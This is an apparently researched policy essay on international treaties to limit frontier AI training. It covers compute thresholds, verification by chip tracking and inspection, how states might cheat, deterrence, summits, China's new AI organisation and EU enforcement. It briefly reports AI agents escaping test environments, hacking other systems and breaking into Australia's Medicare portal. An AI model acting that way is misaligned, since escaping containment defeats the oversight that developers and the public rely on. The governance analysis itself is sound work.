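Other proposals would require less of governments. One is an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the IAEA keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and checks them with inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. An AI agency could keep similar accounts of chips, but it would have nothing to enforce until governments had agreed on a rule. If it copied the IAEA closely, it would also have to refer violators to the Security Council.

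*International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a conditional treaty, which would let developers train very large models if they passed audits. The network of AI safety institutes would examine any project above a compute threshold and could pause it if the risks were unacceptable. Governments might accept this more readily than a ban because it would stop only projects that failed an audit. But the institutes would need to agree on what counts as failing, and China, which is not a member now, would have to join the network.

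Red lines, like those that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024, apply whatever the size of the model. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people urged governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026, but with less than a month left, governments have not done so. About 68,000 people signed another public statement in late 2025, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026). It called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported it. Red lines are easier to explain to voters than a limit in FLOP, but usually nobody can tell that a model has crossed one until a developer has built the model.

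| Proposal | What it limits | Who inspects | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | American and Chinese inspectors, with a technical body | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes |
| Agency like the IAEA | Whatever members agree | The agency's staff | Referral to the Security Council |
| Conditional treaty | Large models that fail an audit | AI safety institutes | An order to pause |
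| Red lines | Dangerous abilities or uses | Undecided | Undecided |

Few of these drafts include much detail on how a limit would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found none that specified when success would bring the treaty to an end. He recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the limit. Members could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice instead of the 12 in MIRI's draft. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, and members would need time to respond if an outsider caught up. A short notice period makes joining less risky for a cautious government, but it also means others can rely less on that government's commitment.

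### How large is a forbidden training run?

An H100 chip can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations per second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. Suppose it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run needs about 32,000 chips, which together draw 45 megawatts. The table shows the same calculation for other limits.

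| Training compute | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 450 MW | A huge data centre with its own power supply or substation |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | A large building with unusual cooling equipment |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | A building that could be a hospital or a factory |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW | Three or four shipping containers |
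| 10²² FLOP | 3 | 4.5 kW | Nothing |

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore much harder to check than one of 10²⁶. A cheater could also use less hardware by training more slowly. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over 13 months would need only about 7,000 chips and 10 megawatts. Hardly any company would train so slowly today, because its rivals would overtake it, but a slow run would be far more attractive under a treaty that held everyone else back.

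### Checking compliance step by step

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 experts and divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer trained its declared models as it claims, and that those models meet the rules. They must also account for all other activity in known data centres, and make sure that no hidden ones exist.

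Compliance checks could most easily start at the factories, because so few companies make advanced AI chips and the parts and machines they depend on. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a data centre. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, but Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States. China's own chip industry is a bigger difficulty, because inspectors would need access to its factories too.

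Tracking new chips would not account for existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but about a million would remain unaccounted for, roughly 30 times as many as a 10²⁶ FLOP training run needs. Identifying a chip's owner also doesn't reveal where the chip is, and Epoch AI's survey of data centres, which looked only for large sites, has located just 15% of the total.

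Each country would have to declare its data centres, and the others would look for any it had left out. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment. In one test, software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records can be ambiguous, because cryptocurrency mines and cold stores, like AI chips, draw a steady load day and night. Inspectors could plausibly visit every data centre above 10 megawatts, since a 2023 estimate put their number between 335 and 1,325. The same estimate put the number above 0.1 megawatts between 10,000 and 30,000.

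These figures are for facilities that nobody is trying to hide. A government could put its chips underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips "cannot be ruled out", a range that includes the 32,000 chips in the example. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public research suggests, but they do not say how small.

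Inspectors would also have to find out what the declared chips were doing. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to do this. The chip could keep a secure record of its work, a separate device could copy the data that passes between chips, or sensors could measure power use, which inspectors could compare with the work the operator had declared.

Suppose the operator of a 32,000-chip data centre says it used a fifth of its capacity on one training run and the rest on answering customers' questions. Inspectors could pick a few short stretches of the run at random, repeat them on their own computers from saved copies of the model, and check whether the results matched. They would then add up the electricity that all the declared work should have needed. If the total was only 60% of the electricity used, the operator would have to explain the rest.

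The comparison must also protect the operator's secrets, because an inspector who could read everything could steal the model. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the analysis on small, guarded clusters that both sides have examined. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence at the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, so that inspectors would not have to attach a device to every chip. This method cannot find undeclared data centres.

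Baker and colleagues' other three layers rely on people: whistleblowers, staff who are interviewed, and spies. A secret project on this scale would involve many engineers, any of whom might talk, though the likelihood would depend on how many people knew and how loyal they were. An engineer in a Chinese or Russian military laboratory would take an enormous risk by speaking to foreigners, and an American with a security clearance could go to prison.

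Governments could use the human methods now, along with satellite images, sales records and visits to data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready to use, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The technical methods will take longer. Many current chips have some security features, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around both the chips' own records and the external devices until researchers have done much more work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip controls able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop. So if governments signed a treaty now, they would have to station inspectors at the largest sites or switch off chips they could not check.

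### Better algorithms and scattered chips

Even perfect monitoring of a fixed limit would become less useful every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Instead of finding a 45-megawatt data centre, inspectors would have to find hardware that fits in a few shipping containers. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. The yearly estimate dates from 2024, before AI models did much of the research, so it may now be too low.

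Members could lower the limit each year to keep pace, but it would soon be too low to check. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies and that a few hundred are critical, so officials could interview a large share of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also considers how to check such restrictions, given the small number of people who can advance the frontier, their need for compute to test ideas, and the likely automation of their work. Automation could make checking harder by leaving inspectors fewer people to question, but it could also make checking easier because automated researchers would run on chips that inspectors could monitor.

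A research ban would block many improvements that also make AI cheaper for hospitals and schools, and someone would have to decide which papers scientists may publish. It would also be hard to enforce against ideas that a few people can test on ordinary computers. A more modest option is to treat a compute limit as a way to gain a few years, and to decide beforehand how to use them.

A developer could also avoid monitoring by spreading its training over many sites, because MIRI's draft does not monitor groups of up to 16 chips. Twenty such groups could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 90 days if the connections between them were fast enough, and each would use only about 22 kilowatts. The draft forbids members to link small groups like this, but enforcing the ban would require detecting the links. Training over slow connections is inefficient but possible. In late 2024 the company Prime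 Intellect used about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train a 10-billion-parameter model on computers on three continents. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 2,000 groups of 16 chips, which would be much harder to organise in secret.

A limit on training does not cover what people do with models that already exist. Scher and colleagues argued in 2025 that current models did not seem capable enough to greatly speed up work on superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That judgment was reasonable at the time, but every year of delay weakens it. MIRI's limits would not have shut down the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, because it was already trained.

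### What if a great power cheats?

If the United States, China or Russia broke a treaty, it could veto any penalty in the Security Council. MIRI's draft avoids the Security Council, but its challenge inspections require consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. Each side would still have spies, satellites and inspectors at declared sites, but the challenge inspection clause fails when one suspects the other of cheating, which is the case both governments would worry about most.

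Removing the accused country's vote from the draft could fix part of this problem, but governments might then refuse to sign. Finke thinks that the great powers in such an agreement would face only minor material penalties, and that their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations. That may be enough for a rule that requires little sacrifice, but it is unlikely to stop a government that expects superintelligence to make it more powerful than all its critics.

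Article XII of the draft would let a member act against a violator without the Council's permission. The Council would review the action afterwards, but the country that attacked could veto any finding against itself. The promise not to retaliate is also hard to believe, since no American president would accept a Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas merely because a treaty called it protective.

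Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could restrain countries without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a country's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. The country would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. If each side expects this, neither should try to race ahead.

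MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, although its name recalls mutual assured destruction. A country can wait until it has suffered a nuclear attack before retaliating, but under MAIM it has to strike first, guessing how close its rival is to succeeding. If it guesses wrongly, it may start a war over a project that would have failed anyway. Sabotage may also achieve little, because the rival can keep copies of its models elsewhere. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli weapon, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

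*Against racing to AGI* considers deterrence promising but accepts some of these limits. It predicts that sabotage would slow AI development rather than stop it permanently, and warns that threatening sabotage could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattack, countries could deter one another only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. OpenAI, Anthropic and their Chinese competitors all have good reasons to improve their security, so deterrence would become more dangerous as they succeeded.

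MAIM would also give Russia a larger role than most treaty proposals do, because Russian hackers and missiles could threaten the countries that lead in AI.

A less violent idea is to let each side switch off the other's chips. Scher and colleagues suggest mutual kill switches, or chips that stop working unless several governments regularly renew their licences. A violator could not veto this penalty. But once banks, hospitals and armies depended on those chips, a government could use the switch as a weapon. The United States and China would each worry that the other might do so during a crisis over Taiwan. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any use of such controls. That protects against abuse, but a violator among those parties could veto the penalty. No secure version of the necessary hardware exists yet.

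None of these schemes is much use against a developer who moves abroad. *From Slaves to Synths?* raises the familiar objection that prohibitions may drive the technology underground or offshore. A developer who moved to Russia, for example, would still struggle to get enough chips, but this would become easier as the number of chips needed fell.

### Would such a treaty concentrate power?

MIRI's draft treaty would require the world's AI chips to be gathered at declared sites, let officials monitor researchers' employment, and put the United States and China in charge. Critics can reasonably object that this creates the kind of power people fear from AI itself. China already uses AI for political surveillance, and an American government could use lists of researchers against its opponents.

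Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of the plan but argue that the present course is worse. They think that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also note that democracies already accept intrusive inspection of dangerous industries. The American nuclear regulator, for example, keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting officials' authority to a narrow purpose and making its use transparent.

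Baker and colleagues would monitor only projects that use thousands of chips for months, using methods that hide the contents of models and data from the inspectors. The burden would then fall on a small number of very large companies and hardly affect universities or start-ups. But this protection depends on the threshold. Officials would need to watch a few hundred large sites if it were set at 10²⁶ FLOP, while a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP or a ban on research would require them to know what many thousands of people were doing.

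The comparison with the present course is persuasive mainly to people who think superintelligence is near. It also leaves part of the objection unanswered. Article XIV would let the Executive Council amend the agreement by itself, while the other members could only make recommendations. Article VI would normally deny AI chips to countries that stayed out. Brazil would therefore have to choose between obeying rules that Washington and Beijing could rewrite at any time and having almost no access to new chips.

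The United States and China could give other members more say while keeping their own vetoes. They could let other members vote on amendments, or agree that an amendment binds only the countries that accept it, which is the usual rule for treaties. Finke's fixed time limit would also help, because Washington and Beijing would have to persuade the other members to renew the agreement. But companies could prepare for the expiry date, perhaps by stockpiling chips and saving research ideas to use as soon as the agreement expires.

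## Should an agreement begin with two powers, a coalition or every state?

In July 1963, after years of failed talks on a complete ban, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks in Moscow to agree to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They opened the treaty to everyone, and more than 100 other countries joined. France and China refused, and France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty still ended most atmospheric testing, because the three founders had done nearly all of it. Negotiators on frontier AI could also begin with the few countries that matter most, with a coalition of willing governments, or with the whole UN.

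### The case for each route

The main argument for starting with the United States and China is that only two governments would have to agree, and a rule that both kept would cover most frontier development. Their talks might still be slow, as the SALT talks were, but the UN's cybercrime treaty took about twice as long as SALT. The drawback is that other countries would have to live with rules they had no part in writing. Although the two governments have good reason to warn each other about runaway agents, they have little reason to check whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili.

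A coalition can demand more of its members because it chooses them, but countries that stay out can enjoy the benefits without contributing. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus modelled 15 regions deciding whether to join a club whose members all charge a minimum price for carbon emissions. Without a penalty for outsiders, the only stable clubs cut emissions very little. When members put a small tariff on all imports from non-members, a large club formed and remained stable.

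Suppose that following a club's AI rules would cost a country $4 billion a year and bring it $1 billion in benefits. The club puts a tariff on goods from countries that stay out. If the country exports $100 billion of goods a year to the club's members, each percentage point of tariff costs it $1 billion, so it will join if the tariff is above 3%. If it exports only $20 billion, each point costs it $200 million and the tariff has to be above 15%, which would probably start a trade war. A club that begins with large markets can therefore use milder penalties.

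Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed something similar for AI. An international organisation would certify countries, not companies, after checking that each country's own regulator enforced minimum standards. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling them specialised chips. A country that failed to enforce these bans could lose its own certificate. International penalties usually fail because nobody can get members to act together, but under this proposal members would have to act together to avoid punishing an outsider. National regulators would deal with the companies, so no foreign inspector would need to enter an American laboratory. The organisation could lend monitoring staff to countries that had too few.

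This would probably work better on countries that buy AI than on those that make it. Members of a carbon club can buy steel from one another. But if Europe, Japan and Australia formed an AI club and the United States did not qualify, a strict import ban would cut the members off from most of the best models and many products made with them. Outsiders might also respond by forming their own club.

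A universal body can claim to speak for everyone, and if its rules applied everywhere, a developer could not escape them by moving. But if it works by consensus, one unwilling member can hold it up, as Russia did at the talks on autonomous weapons in November. Majority voting avoids that, but the states that lose the vote can ignore the result. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear powers has joined it.

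*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) weighed these problems using the history of other international bodies. A strong central institution could stop governments from choosing whichever forum suits them. But it could also be slow and brittle, and would struggle to attract many members while setting strict rules. The paper warned that locking in a badly designed central body might be worse than leaving governance fragmented.

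Robert Keohane and David Victor thought fragmentation could be an advantage for climate policy. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), they observed that governments had built a loose set of treaties, clubs and bilateral deals instead of one regime. They considered this natural when countries' interests differ widely and nobody is sure what will work. Such a "regime complex" can adapt more easily than a single treaty, though its parts may contradict one another. AI governance already looks like this, so the main question is which part should come first and whether the others can build on it.

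### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits, held outside the UN, began with a fairly small coalition and have grown towards universal membership. The table shows who endorsed the main declaration at each summit, using the ministers' statement for Seoul.

| Summit | Endorsed by | United States | China | Russia | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Catastrophic risks |
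| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | No | Safety, innovation, inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes | No | Investment, public benefit |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Access, development |

Despite protests from some members of its governing party, Britain invited China to the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park, but did not invite Russia. The summit's declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. On the second day, the hosts left China out of a smaller group that discussed a more sensitive subject, government testing of models before release.

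In Seoul, 16 companies promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They included Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, although the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement. Nine months later in Paris, safety was only one of several subjects, and French President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI.

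The New Delhi summit was the first in a developing country. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described it as a decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) translates the declaration's opening principle as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". The declaration's seven themes include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, AI for science, and secure and trusted AI. NewsX (2026) reports that the declaration also strongly emphasised national sovereignty.

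Russia and Iran endorsed a declaration in this series for the first time, according to ThePrint (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) listed Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala as late additions. But Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that the text contains no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. Fortune (2026) wrote that many people had hoped the summit would give middle powers a credible way to shape AI, and that some of them left with mixed feelings.

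The declarations became weaker partly because more countries had to accept them. A promise that suits the United States, China, Russia and Iran is unlikely to constrain any of them. But keeping Russia out would not have brought the Bletchley agenda back, because even without Russia, the Paris summit had already moved away from safety. The United States had changed presidents by then, and India, which co-chaired in Paris and hosted the next summit, cared more about development.

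Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: using AI for prosperity and making it trustworthy and safe. The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, in charge and chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028. The Geneva summit will follow the UN's second Global Dialogue by about a month, so many governments will discuss much the same subjects twice. Poorer countries will find this hardest because they have fewer officials to send.

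### China's organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in attendance. In *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the body as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It therefore has its own treaty and is not part of the UN.

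The signatories included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela. Seven more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University. The organization had 38 founding members by 9 November, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in remarks carried by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. None of the members named in these accounts belongs to the G7 or the EU.

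China was the first to ratify the agreement, which its legislature approved on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Maxim Oreshkin, a senior official in President Putin's office, signed for Russia in Shanghai. On 18 November, Vesti reported that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement and told the Foreign Ministry to notify China. Within days of blocking the agenda on autonomous weapons in Geneva, Russia formally consented to an organisation that China leads and hosts.

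The organisation's main purpose is to supply AI rather than restrict it. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet countries, lists the organisation's aims as wider cooperation, better access to AI technology and services, and safe and ethical AI. Guo said it would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. Published accounts mention no inspections or duties for developers, so governments can accept the agreement much more easily than the Council of Europe's convention.

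China has also made other proposals. The government published a white paper on global governance in June, when officials said they were stepping up preparations for the organisation, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The conference that followed the signing produced two action plans, one on development and one on ethics, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). The "Xiong'an Vision" followed in October. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, describes it as a call for UN-centred regulation and more open-source cooperation with developing countries.

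China insists that the UN should be the main channel while building a separate organisation in Shanghai. Although this is a little odd, China gains from both. It has one of the 193 votes in the General Assembly, but it provides the headquarters, the initiative and presumably much of the money for the Shanghai organisation.

*World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) contrasts the organisation with an American approach based on export controls, and describes global governance as dividing into two paths. The membership divides less clearly into rival blocs. The organisation is open to every sovereign state, and two countries that joined it, Brazil and Indonesia, had also signed the Bletchley declaration. Countries like these want models and training from anyone who offers them. They would have to choose a side only if one side forced them to, for example if an American-led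 coalition refused chips to members of the Chinese organisation.

### Who has been absent

The estimate that 118 countries take no part in major discussions of AI comes from the UN advisory body's *Governing AI for Humanity*. In 2024 it examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, a G7 statement and the Bletchley declaration. The 118 countries had taken part in none of them. Only Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States had taken part in all seven.

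The figure slightly exaggerates the gap because it depends partly on which initiatives were chosen, and no outsider can join a G7 statement. Participation has also improved since. The first Global Dialogue in July drew people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), and the New Delhi declaration had three times as many supporters as Bletchley's. But attending a two-day meeting gives a government little influence over rules that others have already drafted.

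Besides computing power and training, developing countries ask for data and models in their own languages, money to take part in negotiations, and a say in the rules before they are settled. Ho and colleagues suggested making access to AI technology or computing resources conditional on joining an agreement. A government that gets subsidised computing time in return for reporting serious incidents has a reason both to sign and to comply. China is already offering such access, apparently without requiring countries to join an agreement.

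### Europe's use of its market

Unlike these forums, the European Union regulates anyone who wants to sell to its 450 million people. According to The Next Web's August 2026 article *The EU can now inspect AI models*, the European Commission has been able since 2 August to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could therefore be fined up to $1.5 billion.

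The first serious test may come soon. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In October The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they contained and tested their models.

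Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over such tests, because the AI Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. If they are right, the law has a large gap, and the Hugging Face breach falls within it. The Commission could still ask whether a company that sells models in Europe manages their risks adequately, and use the breach as evidence. A court may eventually have to decide.

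Market access also gives more leverage over some developers than others. A company can leave a market, and in 2025 Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models excluded people and companies based in the EU. Models that anyone can download are even harder to control. When Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the model. The Trump administration may also respond to a large fine with tariffs.

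Even so, this is the only route so far that gives anyone outside the United States legal power over the leading American laboratories, and it did not need Washington's agreement. But Kenyans have no more say in Brussels than they would in talks between Washington and Beijing, so it shares one of the defects of a bilateral deal.

A wider coalition would need common rules, which the EU's possible partners do not have yet. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all the jurisdictions addressed the same four functions in similar terms but differed in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that defined which models they covered, 15 used a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea used a property of the model and a numerical threshold, and their thresholds differ. A model trained with 5 ×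 10²⁵ FLOP is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below South Korea's of 10²⁶. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme would require these governments to agree first on which models to cover.

### Should a state at war have a seat?

In June 2024 Switzerland held a peace summit on Ukraine and did not invite Russia, which had said it would not come anyway. China stayed away because it wanted both sides to take part. A host that excludes Russia from AI talks may also lose China, and the talks would be much less useful without China.

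Admitting a hostile state can also keep open a channel that no one could reopen later. Russia remains a member of the IAEA, whose monitors have been at the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since September 2022. They could not work there without Russian consent. The Council of Europe could easily justify expelling Russia in 2022, but ordinary Russians then lost the right to take complaints about new abuses to the European Court of Human Rights.

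Ukrainians have strong reasons to object to Russia having a seat. It gives some respectability to a government that is bombing their cities, and Russian diplomats may use it to obstruct business or gather information. Ukraine made a mild form of this objection when it abstained on the UN panel because one of the panel's members was Russian. If Russia joined a body that shared advance warnings about weaknesses in power-station software, its hackers could try to exploit those weaknesses before Ukrainian engineers had fixed them.

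But a general rule against countries at war would be awkward to apply, because it would have excluded the United States and Israel when they attacked Iran in 2026. Excluding countries under sanctions would let whoever imposes the sanctions choose the members, and the United States also has sanctions on many Chinese companies. FATF took a middle course in February 2023, when it suspended Russia and kept Russian officials out of its meetings but still expected Russia to follow the standards and pay its dues.

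The risk of admitting Russia depends mostly on what the members do together. Assessing evidence is fairly safe because the material is public and one expert among 40 has no veto. Sharing alerts about serious incidents is also safe if they describe what happened and omit the method. Work on ISO standards is safe too, since Russia cannot block them alone. But it would be reckless to share the questions used to test whether AI models can help make biological weapons.

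Inspections are an intermediate case, because an agreement gains a good deal if Russia accepts inspectors but very little if Russian officers inspect laboratories in California. The IAEA lets countries refuse particular inspectors, so an AI agreement could have Russia host inspections while other members refused Russian inspectors. Sharing computing power with Russia is impractical as long as American and European export controls forbid sending advanced chips there.

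Voting rules matter at least as much as membership, since a hostile member does far less damage where decisions don't need consensus. A body that wants wide membership should settle its voting rules before inviting states to join, because any later change will need the new members' agreement.

### Which order is most promising?

Starting with the United States and China and letting other states join later follows the approach with the best record in arms control, which produced the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also faces the most obvious obstacle, because the Trump administration supports the bilateral dialogue on condition that it does not lead to global governance. Even under a different president, states that joined later would have to accept a text that two governments had written for themselves. Many countries still resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty for that reason.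 The two powers could reduce the resentment by publishing the terms for joining at the start and letting members vote on later changes.

FATF is a good example of a coalition that grew. The G7 set it up in 1989 with 16 members, and more than 200 countries and territories now promise to follow its standards. But the United States was a founder, and banks everywhere need access to dollars. An AI coalition without the United States would have no comparable leverage. In September 2026 Finland and Norway led 22 countries in calling for mandatory tests of frontier models before release and raising the idea of an oversight body like the IAEA. Mills reports that the United States, China and Britain declined to sign. The declaration may help build support at home, but it cannot make any leading developer submit to a test.

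Trager and colleagues proposed starting with a small group of states while negotiations among all states continued. They thought the small group might help the larger talks, because reluctant governments would know that others could go ahead without them. They wanted governments to agree on the structure within six months of a global summit. Four summits have taken place since they published the proposal, and none has started this work. Starting small while the wider talks continue is still a sound idea, but the threat to go ahead will sway the United States only if the group includes markets that American companies depend on.

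Who should start probably depends on the task. Only the United States and China can begin a binding limit on training, because nobody else could impose one on them. Reporting rules can begin with Europe, Australia and a few other large markets. If those governments used one definition of a serious incident, the United States and China could adopt it for their alert channel without negotiating their own, and the UN's panel could use the published reports. No government would have to join a bloc to do this. The main risk is that each government insists on its own definition, as the 20 middle powers have mostly done so far.
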